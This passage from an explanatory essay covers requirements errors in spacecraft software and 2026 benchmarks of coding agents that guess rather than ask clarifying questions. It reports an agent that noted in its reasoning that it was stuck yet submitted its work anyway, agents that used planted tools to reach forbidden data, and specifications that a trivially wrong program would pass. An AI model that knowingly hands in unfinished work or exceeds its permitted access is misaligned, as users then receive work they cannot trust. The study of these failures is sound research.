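New requirements are not the largest group, which counts against a claim as strong as Leveson's "virtually all". But the table records what people changed, not what had gone wrong. Some of the code changes adjusted a timeout or a filter whose original value may have been what the specification called for.

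None of the 11 requirements replaced one that had been wrong. Four dealt with hardware that had failed or had unexpected limitations. When a damaged solar panel couldn't deploy as planned, engineers added a function to compensate. On another spacecraft, an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, which made the software reset components unnecessarily, so engineers made the software allow for the noise. Engineers changed the software in these cases because nobody could go and repair the hardware.

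The other seven requirements dealt with unusual events. A cloud of debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft, so it could not easily work out its position. In another case, a program requested data just as the data became unavailable, which put its components out of step. Three of the seven were overflows, one of which happened when both units in a redundant pair failed and messages filled a queue.

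Formal verification might have helped with the overflows. A proof that the queue could never overflow would have failed until somebody stated a limit on the number of messages, and the engineers might then have asked whether the limit still held with both units out of action. But trying to prove the software correct would not have led anyone to think of the debris, because that would have taken knowledge of what can happen around a spacecraft, or a lucky guess.

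Lutz and Mikulski doubt that a better requirements process could readily have prevented these cases during development, because the missing requirements involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances. They still think more hazard analysis and contingency planning would be worthwhile on critical missions, since seven of the 11 cases involved rare events. Contingency planning helped in one of the 44 anomalies, when operators closed a leaking valve with a command that somebody had prepared in case the pressure ever became too high.

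This is a serious problem for a specification that people fix in advance. When the solar panel failed to deploy, a domain assumption that had probably been reasonable at launch became false. A proof of the original software would have remained valid, but it would have applied only to a spacecraft with a working panel. People would have had to notice the change, revise the assumption and decide what the software should now do. AI could make the remaining work faster and safer by writing and proving the new code, but only after someone had recognised what was needed. That help would be valuable because an urgent patch can introduce errors of its own, as the two corrected patches in the table show.

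In seven further critical anomalies, projects handled the new requirement by giving operators a new procedure instead of changing the software. One spacecraft had performed a manoeuvre twice because somebody loaded software into a part of memory that was in use, and a procedure now forbids such loading. A new procedure avoids the risk of changing flight software, but the system then depends on people following the procedure every time. In a proof, that becomes another domain assumption. Lutz and Mikulski found several anomalies in which people had not followed procedures, and recommend changing the software when a mistake would have severe consequences.

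Many of the anomaly reports involved no missing requirement. In 31 of the testing reports, the software did what its requirements called for, but the testers had expected something else. One tester assumed a unit would reject commands sent while it was switched off, but it stored them and carried them out when it restarted, as specified. Another tester thought a data channel gave a counter's current value, but it gave the highest value so far. On one spacecraft in flight, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover, and the confusing name led to a defect.

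A proof would have confirmed that the software was correct in each of those 31 cases, and a project that relied on the proof might have taken no further action. Lutz and Mikulski treat the reports as warnings, because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator, and they recommend using such reports to improve the documentation and training. In 26 of the 31 cases, the projects had changed nothing, although the same misunderstanding could have recurred in flight. If AI takes over the testing along with the code and proofs, fewer people will use the system before it enters service, and fewer of these misunderstandings will be found before then.

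## What AI systems do when the stated intent is incomplete

A programmer can question a request that makes no sense, but an AI system judged only against a formal specification has no reason to. Where the specification sets no rule, any behaviour will pass. In an example from Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), a model had to specify a function that finds the elements two lists share. Its specification required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated this "strong", but it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

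A model that has also read the plain-English request will seldom write that program. The harm from such gaps therefore depends on whether AI systems notice them and whether they then ask for clarification or guess.

### Whether coding agents ask

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and, if its developers allow it, ask the user questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 reported issues from open-source projects and had a model shorten each one until important details were missing. Agents got either the full or the shortened version, and another model, which had the full text, played the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless instructed to. When the prompt called questions critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two versions apart 89% of the time, but it asked nothing about 18% of the shortened issues,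 compared with 44% under a neutral prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, when strongly encouraged to ask, did so for about 93% of the issues that were already complete.

Newer models also ask too few questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five facts that people had removed or made vague. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when given every fact, but 9.4% when it had to decide whether to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

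The agents were better at asking than those pass rates suggest, because missing one fact was enough to fail a task. On the software tasks, the best of the four models found 36% of the gaps. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task less than 2% of the time. Noticing a gap wasn't always enough. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

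They also report that, on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request to read. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun. If the specification is settled first, an agent that asks all its questions at that stage would miss most of them, and so might a person who approves the specification.

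Whether an agent asks for clarification also seems to depend on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints left vague or removed. They judged every run against the full original request. The table shows the results when information was removed.

| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
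|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The results in the bottom row are partly due to the study's design. The researchers had planted tools that reached forbidden data, and agents can't be blamed for breaking a rule nobody gave them, though they could have asked what they were allowed to do. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full request. This raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of the runs without a goal and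 in about 4% of those without constraints.

Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint doesn't stop the work from being finished. Many of the missing requirements that led to accidents were constraints, such as a rule about early sensor readings on the Mars Polar Lander.

Requests can have gaps even when their writers try to be thorough. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classed 29 of the 113 task descriptions in one benchmark as underspecified, although their writers had composed them from scratch and reviewed them. It counted a requirement as unclear if the description did not state it and most of the otherwise successful models skipped it.

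Agents do much better when they are told to ask questions and a well-informed client answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 software jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs with no client to question, 49% after an exchange with a simulated client, and 75% when given the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions.

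So asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. But the simulated client had the complete requirements and a second model checking its replies, whereas real clients often work out what they want as they go. In the original conversations, on average, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged after the first quarter of the conversation.

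### SWE-Proof: writing the specification is the hard part

Unlike those experiments, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) involved proofs. It tested the specify-and-prove approach on the 500 issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had used, this time in full. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, and most need only a few changed lines. For each issue, the researchers produced a formal specification of what the repaired code should do, in three verification languages.

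They could do this because they already knew the right answers. The construction went roughly as follows:

1. A model received the issue, the developers' actual fix, the old faulty code and the hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. It wrote a specification.
2. It translated the fixed and the faulty code into the verification language. The fixed code had to pass the verifier and the faulty code had to fail.
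3. A script made small changes to the fixed code, such as replacing one operator with another. Most of the altered versions had to fail too.
4. Other models attacked the result. They looked for a correct program that the specification rejected, or a wrong one that it accepted.

One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that when a histogram was drawn as a stepped outline, the density axis did not stretch to fit all of it. The library had been working out the limits of the outline from a simplified set of its points, and so it could cut off part of the plot. The reference specification describes the box that should enclose the outline:

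- **No points:** if the outline has no points, there is no box.
- **Nothing outside:** for every point (x, y), xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax.
- **No spare room:** some point has x = xmin, some point has x = xmax, and likewise for ymin and ymax.

Leaving out either of the last two conditions would let a bad program through. Without "no spare room", the program could return an enormous box, and the histogram would be tiny. Without "nothing outside", it could draw the box around a single point, since all four sides would touch that point. The proof also assumes that an existing library function returns every point when asked to keep them all. Ma and colleagues tested assumptions like this by running the real functions.

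The user's report doesn't mention boxes or points. Somebody had to find the cause in the code to turn the report into a specification, so the user might not be able to tell whether the specification captured the problem.

Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. The next table shows how often its fix passed the hidden tests, averaged over the three languages where they differ.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
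|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue, with instructions to write and verify against its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The issue and the correct specification | 95.1% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent, but receiving a correct one raised its success by about 10 points. About 3 of those points could come from learning where to make the change, which the specification reveals. That leaves about 7 points, so the rest of the specification's content seems to have helped too.

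Proving the code against the agent's own specifications ruled out almost none of its fixes. When Ma and colleagues also required the code to pass the verifier and match the submitted fix, the success rate fell only from 84.8% to 84.7%. Yet many of the fixes were probably wrong. For the fixes the agent wrote from the issue alone, a model acting as auditor tried to write new tests that the developers' fix passed and the agent's failed. These tests lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, a loss of 134 of the 425 fixes that had passed, or about 32%. (Ma and colleagues describe the loss as 26.8% of the passing fixes, but it is 26.8% of all 500 issues.) Some of the 134 may be acceptable alternatives, because two programs can satisfy the same request and still differ on inputs it doesn't cover.

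A separate experiment shows what was wrong with the agent's specifications. It received only the issue and the code, and had to produce a specification and a program that met it. Three model auditors then checked the specification, and only 56% passed. The auditors distinguished several faults:

| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| It leaves out part of the behaviour the issue requires | 42.5% |
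| It rejects correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| It accepts a faulty version of a function it does cover | 3.9% |
| It makes a false assumption about existing code | 1.9% |

These specifications were usually right about the functions they covered, but they covered too few. A repair often involves several functions, and a proof about one does not constrain the others. Consistent with this, when the agent wrote its own specification but knew where the changes belonged, it resolved and verified 91.1% of the issues, against 84.7% without that help.

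The auditors also examined the specifications the agent wrote while fixing the issues. Of those written for failed fixes, 92% were faulty, as were about half of those written for successful fixes. When a fix succeeded despite a faulty specification, the code was better than the specification, presumably because the agent had also read the issue and knew what such code normally does. As with IronFleet's repeated requests, a system that later rewrote the code from the specification alone could leave out the behaviour that the specification omits.

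### What SWE-Proof measures

The study tested one model, and its auditors were models too, so their verdicts are not conclusive. The issues were easier than most real requests because annotators had already removed those they considered underspecified. Models have also memorised many of these problems, which is why Trinh and colleagues avoided this set. Memorised fixes would raise the score for working from the issue alone, so the true benefit of a correct specification could be larger than 10 points.

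A more serious limit is that no person wrote any of the specifications. A model derived the reference versions from a fix that the developers had already accepted, so "correct" means consistent with that fix. If the developers had misunderstood what their users needed, the reference specification would contain the same misunderstanding. The study measures how well a model can translate a settled intent, so it can't show how often the intent itself is wrong, which is the subject of Leveson's claim.

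Depending on the language, between 11 and 37 of the 500 reference specifications had to include information missing from the public issue, because the hidden tests checked behaviour that appeared only in the developers' discussion or in their fix. In one case, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complained about a threshold and proposed capping it at 1. The developers set it to infinity instead, and the hidden test requires infinity. An agent that did exactly what the user proposed would fail the test. However skilled it was at formal translation, it would have had to ask the developers to find out which value they wanted.

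Some changes can't be specified this way. Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks, and it failed on 22 of them in every verification language. Most of these 22 tasks involved renaming or moving code without changing the values it computed. A specification of what a function returns can't distinguish the old version from the new one, even though other programs may depend on the name.

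### The case for AI that helps people state their intent

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, accepts that specifications are the bottleneck and argues that AI can help remove it through "intent formalization", which means turning what a user informally wants into statements a computer can check. These range from a single test, such as an input with its expected output, to a full formal specification. A team can start with a few tests and go further only where mistakes would be serious.

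One of his examples is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every repeated number gone and expects 1, 3, 4. A model will usually write the first version, and a proof that the code meets a specification based on the same reading would succeed. But a user who sees both results together can immediately say which one they meant.

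TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, looks for such cases automatically. It has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates, and TiCoder keeps the approved examples as tests for later versions. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but an effect that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

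The method works because recognising a wrong result is much easier than thinking of a missing rule. Users also don't have to read formulas, which even experts misread. And the method addresses misunderstandings, the most common kind of requirements bug in Vinter's study.

Comparing several versions of the code and asking about their differences might even have helped with a serious error like the Mars Polar Lander's. If a model had written ten versions of the touchdown code, some might well have cleared the old sensor reading while others kept it. The system could then have asked, "A leg sensor signals contact twice at 1,500 metres and then returns to normal. Should the engines stop at 40 metres?" Any engineer on the project would have said no, even one who had never heard of the false signals in the leg tests.

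Tools can also look for gaps in a specification before anyone writes the program. One method that Lahiri describes takes a correct pair of input and output, alters the output, and checks whether the specification rejects it. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, changing the correct output to an empty list would expose the gap in the specification that the experts had rated "strong". The method depends on correct examples, which Lahiri says can come only from the user because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

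Models can also learn to write better specifications. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models state a program's required result twice, once as a logical description and once as a check that a computer can run. They proved that the two forms agree for their training problems, then ran the check on test cases to get a quick score, which they used as a reward in training. On 300 programming puzzles, a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate at producing an acceptable specification within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%.

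"Acceptable" meant passing the tests and satisfying model judges, which is a weaker standard than being correct. The reference specifications for those 300 puzzles had passed similar checks, yet a manual review and later proofs found errors in 22 of them (7%). Nine of the errors were misunderstandings shared by both forms, so proving that the forms agreed could not reveal them. The 7% error rate is low compared with the failure rate in SWE-Proof, but a programming puzzle normally states all its requirements and concerns a single function.

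Training can also improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that uncovered a missing fact and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software. Agents' tendency to guess is therefore probably not permanent.

### Which errors a question can reach

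A question helps only if the person who receives it knows the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that some models wasted questions on details of the code that a user would not know, while the Claude models more often asked how the software should behave. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise treats whether users can answer as a separate problem from whether the answer would be useful. The requirements errors in earlier sections differ in where the missing fact was:

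| Who had the missing fact | Example | What could have brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| The person making the request | Whether "remove duplicates" keeps one copy | A question with a concrete example |
| Somebody else on the project | Ariane 5's planned trajectory | A written assumption that reaches the right engineer |
| Nobody, but a trial could have supplied it | How quickly pilots respond to MCAS among other warnings | A realistic simulator test |
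| Nobody until it happened | A debris cloud blinding a spacecraft | Experience in operation, or a lucky guess |

AI systems should be most useful in the top row, and almost all the evidence from TiCoder and SWE-Clar comes from there. In both, the person or model being questioned had access to the answers.

AI systems could also help with the cases in the second row, though no experiment here has tested this. A system that reads all of a project's documents might detect that one team's assumption conflicts with another team's data, which is hard for people who see only their own part. But on Ariane 5, a system given only the unit's specification would have had to detect that the trajectory was missing and request it.

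In the bottom two rows, neither the user nor the AI has the missing fact. A model may be able to suggest general dangers, such as sensor failures and debris, faster than a tired team could, which might help specifiers who haven't thought of them. But engineers still have to measure how a particular sensor behaves and how long a particular crew will take.

Asking for a missing detail can even do harm if the person confidently gives a wrong answer. Suppose an AI system helping to specify MCAS had asked how quickly pilots would counter an unwanted nose-down movement. Boeing's engineers would have said three seconds, and official guidance supported that figure. The system would have recorded it as confirmed by the people responsible, and a later proof would have relied on it.
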